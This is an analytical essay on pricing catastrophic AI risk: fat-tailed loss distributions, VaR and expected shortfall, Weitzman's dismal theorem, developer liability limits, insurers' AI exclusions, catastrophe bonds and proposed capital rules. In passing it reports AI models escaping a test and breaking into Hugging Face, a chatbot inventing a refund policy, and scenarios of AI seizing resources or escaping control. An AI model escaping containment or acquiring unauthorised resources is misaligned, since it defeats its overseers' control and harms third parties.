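Analysts often estimate α with the Hill method. They take the k largest losses, average their logarithms, subtract the logarithm of the smallest of them, and divide 1 by the result. The standard error is roughly α/√k. With 100 large losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. For the developer in the table, the ES could be anything from $135 million to infinity.

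An analyst would need about 465 large losses to rule out an infinite mean when α is really 1.1. The method works only in the tail, so analysts usually apply it to the largest 1% to 5% of a record. The full record would therefore need at least 9,300 entries.

The average of past losses tends to understate the true mean. At an α of 1.1, the true mean is $11 million, but half of all records with 1,000 losses would have an average below about $6 million. This is because more than half of the true mean comes from very large losses that make up fewer than one in 1,000. Most records contain too few of these losses, and a few records contain a gigantic one.

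When α is 0.9, the true mean is infinite, so the average loss has no fixed value to approach. It would typically be about $14 million after 1,000 losses and about $40 million after a million. It would seem to settle for long periods, until a single loss pushed it up again. Every real record of losses has a finite average, so a finite average cannot rule out an infinite mean, as Chen and Wang stress.

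### How fat is the tail of AI losses?

Chen and Wang collect estimates of α from many fields. Studies of cyber losses and nuclear accidents found values of 0.6 to 0.7. Estimates for earthquake losses run from 0.6 to 1.5, and the estimate for pandemic deaths is below 1. In operational loss data that the Basel Committee collected from banks, α ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight business lines and was below 1 in six of them.

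*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) finds that economic losses and deaths from climate extremes have fat tails but finite means.

The cyber estimates are the closest to AI. With an α of 0.65 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the 99% VaR is $1.19 billion and the ES is infinite. But these estimates describe past cyber incidents in general, and it is unclear whether losses caused by AI follow the same pattern. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure AI agents, uses a public database of cyber incidents to check that its categories of loss are realistic, but not to estimate how often agents will cause claims.

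Nagaraj and Lee identify a bias in such records. Most attackers want money, so they choose profitable targets and cause limited damage. An attacker who wants destruction would instead target a system on which many institutions depend. Suppose that such an attacker causes $50 billion of damage in 1% of years, and that ordinary criminals cause at most $1 billion in all other years. The 99% ES is then $50 billion, however much damage the ordinary criminals cause within that limit. But the record consists almost entirely of their attacks, so a tail fitted to it would describe their losses rather than the destructive attacker's, even if the record were longer.

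Experts could choose the tail index instead. Perrier suggests this for the method of borrowing "lookalike" distributions described earlier, where experts would set the extreme part's shape parameter, ξ = 1/α, until data are available. The average extreme loss is finite if an expert sets ξ to 0.9 but infinite if the expert sets it to 1. Knowledge of AI seems unlikely to help anyone decide between the two.

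*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a theory of how AI could produce a fat tail. In its model, a control parameter varies at random, such as the computing power behind an AI system or the intensity of attacks on it. There is no loss until the parameter crosses a threshold, when the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be enormous. Perrier argues that the losses then follow something like a Pareto distribution.

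This works if the loss grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. For example, a loss proportional to 1 divided by the distance from the threshold would have an α of 1, for the same reason that dividing $1 million by a random number does. In Perrier's worked example, however, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so the loss is small just beyond the threshold and large only far beyond it. Losses then have a fat tail only if the control parameter already has one. The paper describes how a fat tail could arise, but it contains no loss data and so gives no evidence that AI losses have one.

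The closest thing to data comes from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see signs that the tail is getting fatter. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false claims in Google's AI search results. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful death suits, which might each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

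These cases suggest that the largest losses are growing, but that can happen without α falling. Trout and colleagues also report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. With four times as many incidents and an α of 1.5, the largest loss would typically be about 2.5 times as large even if the tail had not changed. The increase from a refund to a lost contract is far greater than that, but it rests on a few well-known cases. Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control extreme risks, and they do not estimate α when they discuss these cases.

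They also report that use of AI grew even faster than incidents, so the number of incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, although they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Fewer incidents would lower VaR. But if α is 1 or less, preventing 80% of incidents at random still leaves ES infinite, because the remaining incidents have the same distribution of sizes.

With so little evidence, an analyst might reasonably refuse to calculate an ES for AI catastrophes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows VaR and ES only where there is a defensible loss distribution and otherwise calls for stress scenarios.

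### When sharing losses makes VaR worse

Sharing risks normally makes extreme losses less likely for each participant. Suppose two AI developers with independent losses agree to split every loss equally. Each pays more than $10 billion if either suffers a loss above $20 billion. If α is 1.5, a loss above $20 billion is about 35% as likely as one above $10 billion. Either developer could suffer it, which roughly doubles the chance, so each developer's chance of paying more than $10 billion falls to about 70% of what it was.

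If α is 0.65, a loss above $20 billion is still 0.64 times as likely as one above $10 billion. If two developers split all their losses equally, each pays half as much per loss but faces twice as many losses. Each developer's chance of paying more than $10 billion rises to about 1.3 times what it was, because large losses are common enough that the extra losses outweigh the smaller share of each.

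With an α of 0.65 and a minimum loss of $1 million, each developer alone has a 99% VaR of $1.19 billion. If their losses were always identical, their combined VaR would be the sum of the two, $2.39 billion. With independent losses it is about $3.5 billion, so independence, which normally protects a portfolio, makes its VaR worse here.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that pooling raises VaR at every confidence level for independent Pareto losses with the same α, if α is 1 or less. The result also holds if one developer's large losses make the other's less likely. When the mean is finite, pooling can raise VaR at some levels, as with the two risky bonds described earlier, but never at all of them. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later work extending the result to Pareto losses with different distributions.

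In 2006, Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin discussed the consequences of infinite-mean operational losses for banks. If a bank calculates a VaR for each business line and adds them up, the total could be too low when most of the lines have an α below 1. The bank would expect the total to be cautious, since the lines are unlikely to have their worst years together.

ES can't be used to tell whether sharing helps, because it is infinite with or without sharing. Regulators prefer ES partly because it never penalizes diversification, but that advantage disappears when the mean is infinite. An upper limit on losses makes ES usable again, but a limit of $10 trillion would leave the VaRs at $1.19 billion and $3.5 billion, so sharing would still look harmful under VaR.

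### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Ordinary statistical learning can also produce an infinite mean, even when no one assumes a Pareto distribution. Weitzman (2009) showed this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and called the result the dismal theorem.

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is C. Weitzman works with ln C, which is 0 if consumption stays the same, about −0.7 if it halves and about −4.6 if it falls by 99%.

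Suppose that ln C follows a bell curve. If people knew its variance, the tail would be thin and the model would give finite answers. But they have to learn the variance from a limited number of observations, such as scientific studies. In Bayesian learning, they start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible variances, and narrow it as evidence comes in. However much evidence they have, they still assign some probability to very large variances. Their forecast of ln C therefore averages bell curves over all the variances they consider possible, including some very wide ones. This average is a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre.

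Weitzman's argument also depends on how much people value consumption when they have little of it. He uses a standard utility function in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. With an η of 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption falls by half and 10,000 times as much when it falls by 99%. If η is at least 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

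As consumption falls, its probability density shrinks but the value of an extra unit rises. Suppose the density shrinks as the tenth power of the distance. Between a ln C of −10 and one of −20, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of nearly 500 million. The gap widens further out, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. People should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount of present consumption per unit of guaranteed future consumption, when the guaranteed amount is small. More evidence thins the tail, but no finite amount of evidence makes the average finite.

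### A cap based on the value of life

Nobody would really pay an infinite price, so Weitzman sets a floor, D, below which consumption cannot fall. It depends on a number λ, which resembles the value of a statistical life (VSL) but is measured in multiples of present consumption:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

If η is 2 and λ is 100, Weitzman's rough figure for an individual life, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher than 100 for civilization as a whole, but has no way to measure it.

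All the answers are now finite, but they depend on λ. In Weitzman's example of a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it if λ is 1,000. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The VSL, which comes from small risks to individuals, is weak evidence for choosing among these figures.

### How much of the theorem survives?

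The economist William Nordhaus objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs strong assumptions. It requires both fat tails and utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption about utility would commit society to spending $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. In a simplified version where the fall in consumption has a Pareto tail, expected utility is infinitely bad only if risk aversion exceeds the tail index by more than 1.

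Nordhaus then estimated the index from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Estimates from this and a smaller data set ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Even at the lowest estimate, risk aversion would have to be above 3.3, while Weitzman used 2. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions but weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because these countries could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

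Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for a utility function to let the value of an extra unit of consumption rise without limit. If that value has an upper bound, willingness to pay is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Millner's review of the debate, *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), found this line of criticism the strongest. Other critics had pointed out that an infinite price for the first guaranteed unit does not mean society should give up everything, because the price falls once people have secured some future consumption. Millner replied that no climate policy can guarantee future consumption, and that without the guarantee the problem can return. An upper limit on warming, which some critics had also assumed, does not remove the infinity if consumption could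 reach zero below that limit.

A different utility function removes the infinity, but choosing one means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for society, which is an ethical question. Millner shows that social welfare can fall without limit even if every individual's utility has a lower bound, because a tiny number of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. The usual welfare functions also handle changes in population size badly, which matters because a catastrophe could kill many people. Millner prefers a function that adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds a critical level, which reduces the weight of catastrophes.

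A simpler objection is that humanity has a finite amount of property and a finite number of lives to lose. If we put a finite price on both, the expected loss must be finite, whatever the shape of the tail.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, largely accepts this and calls infinity "a side show". Analysts can easily remove it by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution, but the finite answer then depends on how they did it. Weitzman compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, so analysts cannot tell from evidence about moderate warming which is right. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% under the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million under the thin-tailed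 one.

This reply is convincing because the critics showed that the infinity depends on optional assumptions, but did not establish a cap that everyone should accept. The argument also applies to AI, since there is little evidence about its extremes. Weitzman's 2009 paper lists "runaway computer systems" among other catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as a reason to keep studying extreme events.

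### Where to cut the tail

The same problem affects ES. Suppose again that the annual loss is at least $1 million, but that no loss can exceed a fixed limit. The 99% ES is then as follows.

| Largest possible loss | α = 1.1 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $223 million | $494 million | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $407 million | $1.66 billion | $13.9 billion |
| $10 trillion | $524 million | $3.51 billion | $78 billion |
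| $3.3 quadrillion | $612 million | $7.45 billion | $611 billion |
| No limit | $724 million | infinite | infinite |

The $3.3 quadrillion figure is the rough price of every American life from the earlier discussion of extinction. Raising the limit from $100 billion to that figure increases the ES by half when α is 1.1, and 44-fold when α is 0.65, the value suggested by the cyber studies. A capital requirement could therefore depend mainly on the price assigned to extinction, which has no sound basis. A low limit, like the cutoff in Enríquez's "AI-VaR", avoids this problem only by leaving out the catastrophes.

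A developer's net worth is another possible limit, because a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it owns. If α is 0.65 and the developer is worth $20 billion, the 99% ES of its payments is $6.9 billion. If it is worth $1 billion, the ES is $1 billion, so the poorer developer appears safer. The damage to everyone else is the same in both cases, and the 99% ES of that damage would be $78 billion if total losses could reach $10 trillion.

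## Whose losses would the distribution measure, and what can insurers price?

A bank's VaR measures what the bank itself loses, which suits regulators who mainly want to stop banks from failing. But an AI developer can do enormous harm to other people and stay solvent. That harm enters the developer's loss distribution only if the developer loses money because of it, for example through damages, a fine, lost customers or a higher insurance premium.

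### A $1.42 trillion loss and a $50 billion company

Suppose criminals use an AI model to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, a loss of $1.42 trillion at the official value of a statistical life. The developer has $50 billion of assets that a court can seize to pay a judgment. To win, the victims' families would have to show that the model made the attack possible and that the developer is legally responsible. Suppose they have a one-in-three chance. Limited liability protects the shareholders' other property, so the developer pays $50 billion if it loses and nothing if it wins. On average it pays $16.7 billion, or 1.2% of the harm.

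If such an epidemic has a 1.5% annual probability, as in the expert forecasts used earlier, the two loss distributions look like this:

| Measure | Loss to society | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $21.3 billion | $250 million |
| 99% VaR | $1.42 trillion | $0 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $1.42 trillion | $25 billion |
| 99.9% VaR | $1.42 trillion | $50 billion |

The developer's 99% VaR is zero because it pays in only 0.5% of years. At 99.9%, the VaR no longer depends on uncertainty about the verdict, but it is still only 1/28 of the harm.

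Limited liability also weakens the developer's incentive to reduce the harm, an effect economists call the judgment-proof problem. A safeguard that cut the deaths from 100,000 to 10,000 would be worth about $19 billion a year to society. But the remaining loss would be $142 billion, so the developer would still pay $50 billion whenever it lost in court. The safeguard would not change the developer's loss distribution, so a capital requirement based on that distribution would not fall.

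Some developers have more than $50 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing. With that much to seize, the average payment would rise to 3.1% of the harm. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers would compete with the victims for the money.

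Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap it at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to an analysis by the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If a company pays $200,000 a year and a faulty answer costs it $10 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property claims, against which OpenAI and several rivals protect their customers. The cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, such as the victims of an epidemic.

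Anthropic's listing documents describe AI's risks to investors at length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that it also told them a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The omission is unsurprising, since a prospectus is written for investors, but it means a regulator cannot use one to estimate social losses.

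### What developers have actually paid

Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion for using pirated books to train its Claude models. A federal judge gave final approval in July 2026 to the settlement, which covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit and reports that several appeals have followed.

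The sum is large mainly because the books are easy to count and the law sets damages for each one. US copyright law lets courts award from $750 to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, without proof of what the owner lost. At the official value of a statistical life, $1.5 billion is equivalent to about 106 deaths. Few people would say pirating the books was as bad as killing 106 people, yet a lawsuit over a single death might settle for $10 million.

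A dangerous incident can cost the developer very little. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to give it leverage. If a regulator ranked harms by what developers had paid, book piracy would look far more serious than this break-in.

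### Which AI risks do insurers cover?

Insurance is a practical test of whether anyone can price a harm, because an insurer has to set a premium and loses money if it is too low. But the insurer prices only what it might have to pay its customer, up to the policy's limit.

Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that do not mention AI, which the industry calls silent coverage. Insurers did not allow for these losses when they set their premiums, so silent coverage is not evidence that they can price AI losses.

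Many insurers now want to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove the defendant's cover.

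Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the insurers that asked state regulators to allow AI exclusions. Regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An insurance marketplace cited by Rosanes counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

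These are filings, and an insurer whose exclusion is approved does not have to use it. AIG, for example, has no current plans to apply its exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly but thinks some will charge more for AI risk instead.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, published a table comparing 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 have cover, nine have limited cover and 90 have none. Reading the table as showing what businesses cannot insure, as CSIS does, exaggerates the gap, because a business usually needs only one policy to cover a given risk. Even if every risk were covered by exactly one kind of policy, 98 combinations would still have no cover.

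Insurance covered risks including privacy breaches, discrimination by hiring tools, and injuries and property damage caused by faulty AI. Insurers can now use a standard exclusion to remove cover for such injuries and damage from general liability policies.

Businesses can also buy separate AI policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has coverage of up to $300 million for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay for the pirated books. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries. Such a subsidiary can organize a developer's reserves, but the developer still bears any loss that an outside insurer doesn't cover.

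Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data on incidents, agree on safety standards and test the systems they cover. They cite nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s had little data but estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

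This is good evidence that specialists can price some new technologies, but reactors change far more slowly than AI models. Trout also works for a company that sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in the market growing. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent because, after more than two decades, it covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses.

Even in this optimistic forecast, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none for larger "societal-scale" risks, such as bioterrorism or loss of control.

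### One large claim or ten thousand small ones

Insurers can pay a very large single claim, but thousands of smaller claims in the same year can be much more dangerous to them. An insurer that covers one company for $500 million knows the most it can lose, and can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, they average out, and the 99.9% VaR is only about $132 million. Now suppose all 10,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and in one year out of a hundred a flaw in the model harms them all. The expected cost is still $100 million, but the 99.9% VaR is $10 billion. The capital needed above the expected cost rises from about $32 million to $9.9 billion, roughly 300 times as much. Selling more of these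 policies doesn't help, because each one adds another claim to the same bad year.

Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a shared flaw is a realistic worry. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The danger is smaller than the market shares suggest, because each provider runs several different models and most application developers keep a rival's model as a backup.

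The insurer's payout also depends on how the contract defines an event. Suppose a chatbot gives the same false advice to 1,000 people, who each lose $1 million, and its operator has a policy that pays up to $10 million per event. The insurer owes $10 million if a court counts one event, but $1 billion if it counts 1,000 and the policy has no annual limit. Insurers similarly fought over billions of dollars that depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center were one event or two.

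Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This makes the remaining claims more independent and so easier to price. But a loss distribution fitted only to the remaining claims would leave out these shared failures, which could cause most of the losses in the worst years.

### Making developers pay for more of the harm

Several proposals are meant to close the gap between private and social loss. Some require a price for the harm itself, while others require only an agreed payout.

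The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to use punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost. No court could collect the full cost of a catastrophe afterwards, so Weil would have developers pay for the risk earlier, when the same kind of danger causes a smaller accident. The award would be:

punitive damages = (probability of catastrophe × harm the developer could not pay for) / probability of the smaller accident

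Suppose a developer with $50 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing the $1.42 trillion epidemic. It could not pay for $1.37 trillion of that harm, which averages $13.7 million a year. Suppose it also has a 1% chance each year of a smaller accident that costs $50 million and reveals the same danger. After that accident, the court would add $1.37 billion in punitive damages to the $50 million. The developer would therefore expect to pay an extra $13.7 million a year, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise not pay for.

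This would give the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe, but the court would have to estimate both the catastrophe's cost in dollars and its probability. If the probability were one in 1,000, the punitive damages would be $137 billion, and the developer could not pay those either. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and in the example they are 27 times as large. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, so relying on punitive damages may conflict with attempts to expand insurance.

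A liability pool needs only a payout sum, not a loss distribution. Under the Price-Anderson Act, US nuclear operators have about $500 million of private insurance for an accident. If the damage is greater, the operators jointly contribute up to about $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop. CSIS favours a similar structure for AI, with an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers promised $4 billion each, the fund and a $500 million insurance layer would cover 1.4% of the $1.42 trillion loss.

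The main advantage of a pool is that it would give each developer a financial reason to check the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an organization to inspect one another's plants, and serious incidents became much rarer. But unlike a reactor, whose location regulators know, a faulty AI model can cause damage in thousands of businesses at once, so the pool would need a clear rule for which losses count as one AI accident.

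Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors to cover claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue these bonds through a separate legal entity, which holds the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose that amount.

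The proposal assumes investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want that 2% back, plus four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk, so the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The larger sum is about 0.04% of the $1.42 trillion loss.

The contract also has to state what triggers the payout. One option is a court award, which is accurate but slow. Another is total AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about who was responsible but gives each developer less reason to be careful. A third is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. Nobody would then have to price the harm, so a bond could cover even a loss of control that people survive. But the payout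 would be the sum named in the contract, whatever the actual damage.

Supporters also hope to infer from bond prices how likely investors think a catastrophe is, but the estimate would be rough. A 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% a year if investors want twice the expected loss on top for taking the risk, but only 1.7% if they want six times as much. Investors would also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they would not be alive to spend the money.

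Government backstops cover losses that are too large for private companies. Britain created one for terrorism, Pool Re, after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market, and the US terrorism programme described earlier is another. To set one up for AI, a legislature has to decide where private cover ends, how much the government will pay above that, and who certifies that an AI catastrophe has happened. It can decide all of this without putting a price on the harm. But vague wording can lead to expensive disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya worm, because the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied.

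Under a government backstop, the developer pays for the social loss only if the government charges for the cover. Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encourages risk-taking, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest surplus. To charge a developer in proportion to its risk, the government would again need a price for the harm and its probability. For the epidemic at the start of this section, covering losses above the developer's $50 billion would cost about $20.6 billion a year.

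## What do risk-based AI requirements lose without a common loss scale?

Two proposals from 2026 would make requirements for AI developers rise with risk without estimating harm in money. One measures risk mainly by computing power and the other by revenue. Both give every model a number, but that number is not an amount of harm, which limits how a regulator can use it.

### Measuring risk by computing power

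Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts bank capital rules to the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. In place of risk-weighted assets, Mehta proposes "effective compute-at-risk" (ECAR), a rough measure of how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect, on a scale where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

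Mehta's example is a research agent that about 400 staff use. It also writes code that other products use. With a C of 3 × 10²⁶, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, its ECAR is about 3.2 × 10²⁵ weighted operations. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for A and R, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the ECAR to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. This is a sensible rule because developers who withhold information can face stricter requirements.

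Two more measures affect the outcome. The first is the number of hours testers have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight given to testers who depend on the developer or have limited access to the model. This weighting reduces the agent's 1,680 hours to 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The second is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The agent scores 0.62 but needs 0.75. The developer must therefore isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from writing code into the shared system, freeze its user base and pay for an independent evaluation. Mehta calls such requirements "buffers", but the developer doesn't set aside money to cover losses.

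A weighted operation doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of harm. Under the formula, halving a model's reach exactly offsets doubling its training compute, but Mehta gives no evidence for this. The meaning of a unit also changes over time, because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leaders. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the research agent's A would halve. Its ECAR would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier without becoming any safer. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous together, no A would change. Mehta would tighten requirements when the industry's total ECAR rises quickly, but that total wouldn't reflect such a change. Two other signals, dangerous-capability tests and benchmark trends, might reveal it.

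Regulators could check some of the weights. An hour of testing by the developer's own team counts as 0.3 hours, and an hour of testing by a government institute with limited access counts as 0.4. If the internal team kept finding twice as many serious flaws per hour as the institute, these weights would look wrong.

Checking ECAR itself is much harder. Suppose two models have the same ECAR, and one contributes to 30 deaths while the other causes a $2 billion outage. To decide whether they deserved the same score, a regulator would need to know how many dollars of damage are as bad as a death. Mehta hopes to test the measures in simulated incidents, but these would test the emergency response, such as how quickly officials sort reports and how long an intruder goes unnoticed. They would not show whether a model with twice the ECAR can do twice the harm.

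### Measuring risk by revenue

Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, proposed in an online post that developers hold reserves equal to a share of their token revenue. Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text. The percentages he gave for that share are illustrative.

| Type of model | Outputs that can be formally proved correct | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
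|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with a restricted domain | More than 80% | 1–3% |
| General and audited | Some | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and opaque | Few or none | 20–35% or more |

A developer with $20 billion of token revenue would hold $4 billion to $7 billion if its models were in the bottom row, and $200 million to $600 million if they were in the top row. This difference gives developers a strong incentive to build models whose outputs people can check.

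The reserve is calculated from revenue, which depends on prices as well as danger. If a developer halved its prices and usage stayed the same, its reserve would halve. A model that anyone could download for free would need no reserve, and neither would Mehta's research agent, because it has no paying customers. If a customer spent $50 on tokens while designing a pathogen, those tokens would add at most $17.50 to the reserve at the 35% rate.

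One objection is that bank rules deal with financial risks, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or losing their livelihoods. Chatwell agrees that the non-financial risks matter more, but replies that policymakers can control money and that it is "probably the only stick they have to hand". This is a reasonable defence of the reserve as an incentive, but a regulator would then have to judge the percentages by whether they change developers' behaviour, as with a tax, rather than by whether the reserve would cover the losses.

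Because the reserve is in dollars, regulators could compare it with what developers pay out. If developers of audited general models regularly paid claims worth more than 10% of their token revenue, the rate would be too low. This test works only for harms that lead to payments. The proposal also doesn't specify how often the reserve should cover claims, so a single claim that exceeded it would be weak evidence that the rate is too low.

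### Can safeguards take the place of capital?

Nagaraj and Lee, who write for themselves and not for the Federal Reserve, argue that nothing can play the role of capital for AI agents. This is because harms have no common unit, and the safeguards that would have to take capital's place are not interchangeable.

A bank can use the same dollar to cover a bad loan or a fraud, but a company that runs AI agents cannot use its reviewers' time to undo a payment or its backups to spot a leak. These safeguards also work differently. Human review stops some harmful actions, the ability to undo an action reduces the damage from the rest, and an off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

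Unlike a dollar of capital, a unit of safeguards does not offset a fixed amount of loss. In a simulation with made-up figures, Nagaraj and Lee found that the first units of review each cut the 99% value-at-risk (VaR) of a customer session by about $4,056, while the last ones each cut it by only $589. They add that only prevention works against irreversible harms.

The point that AI safeguards are not interchangeable is weaker than the point about units. Sprinklers and security guards are not interchangeable either, but a factory owner can compare them by the dollars of loss each prevents. If every harm from an AI agent had a dollar value, a regulator could estimate the loss remaining after all safeguards and require capital against it. Diminishing returns would complicate the estimate but not prevent it.

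### Which of two models is safer?

Suppose a regulator expects model A to cause 10 deaths and $1 billion of damage in a year, and model B to cause 40 deaths and $0.8 billion of damage. Model A would cause 30 fewer deaths but $200 million more damage. It is safer if a death counts for more than about $6.7 million ($200 million divided by 30), and B is safer if a death counts for less.

| Price of a death | Total for A | Total for B | Safer model |
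|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1.02 billion | $0.88 billion | B |
| $6.7 million | $1.07 billion | $1.07 billion | Neither |
| $14.2 million | $1.14 billion | $1.37 billion | A |

Without a dollar value for a death, the regulator can't add up the harm from either model or say which is safer, but the value doesn't have to be exact. Model A also comes out safer at the US Department of Transportation's low test value of about $8.1 million per death, so anyone who accepts the department's range can rank the two.

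A regulator can rank two models without a common loss scale when one is worse on every kind of harm. If the models' rankings on each kind of harm are unrelated, this happens in half of comparisons with two kinds of harm, but in only 1 in 64 with seven. The true share is probably higher, because a more capable model is often more dangerous in several ways.

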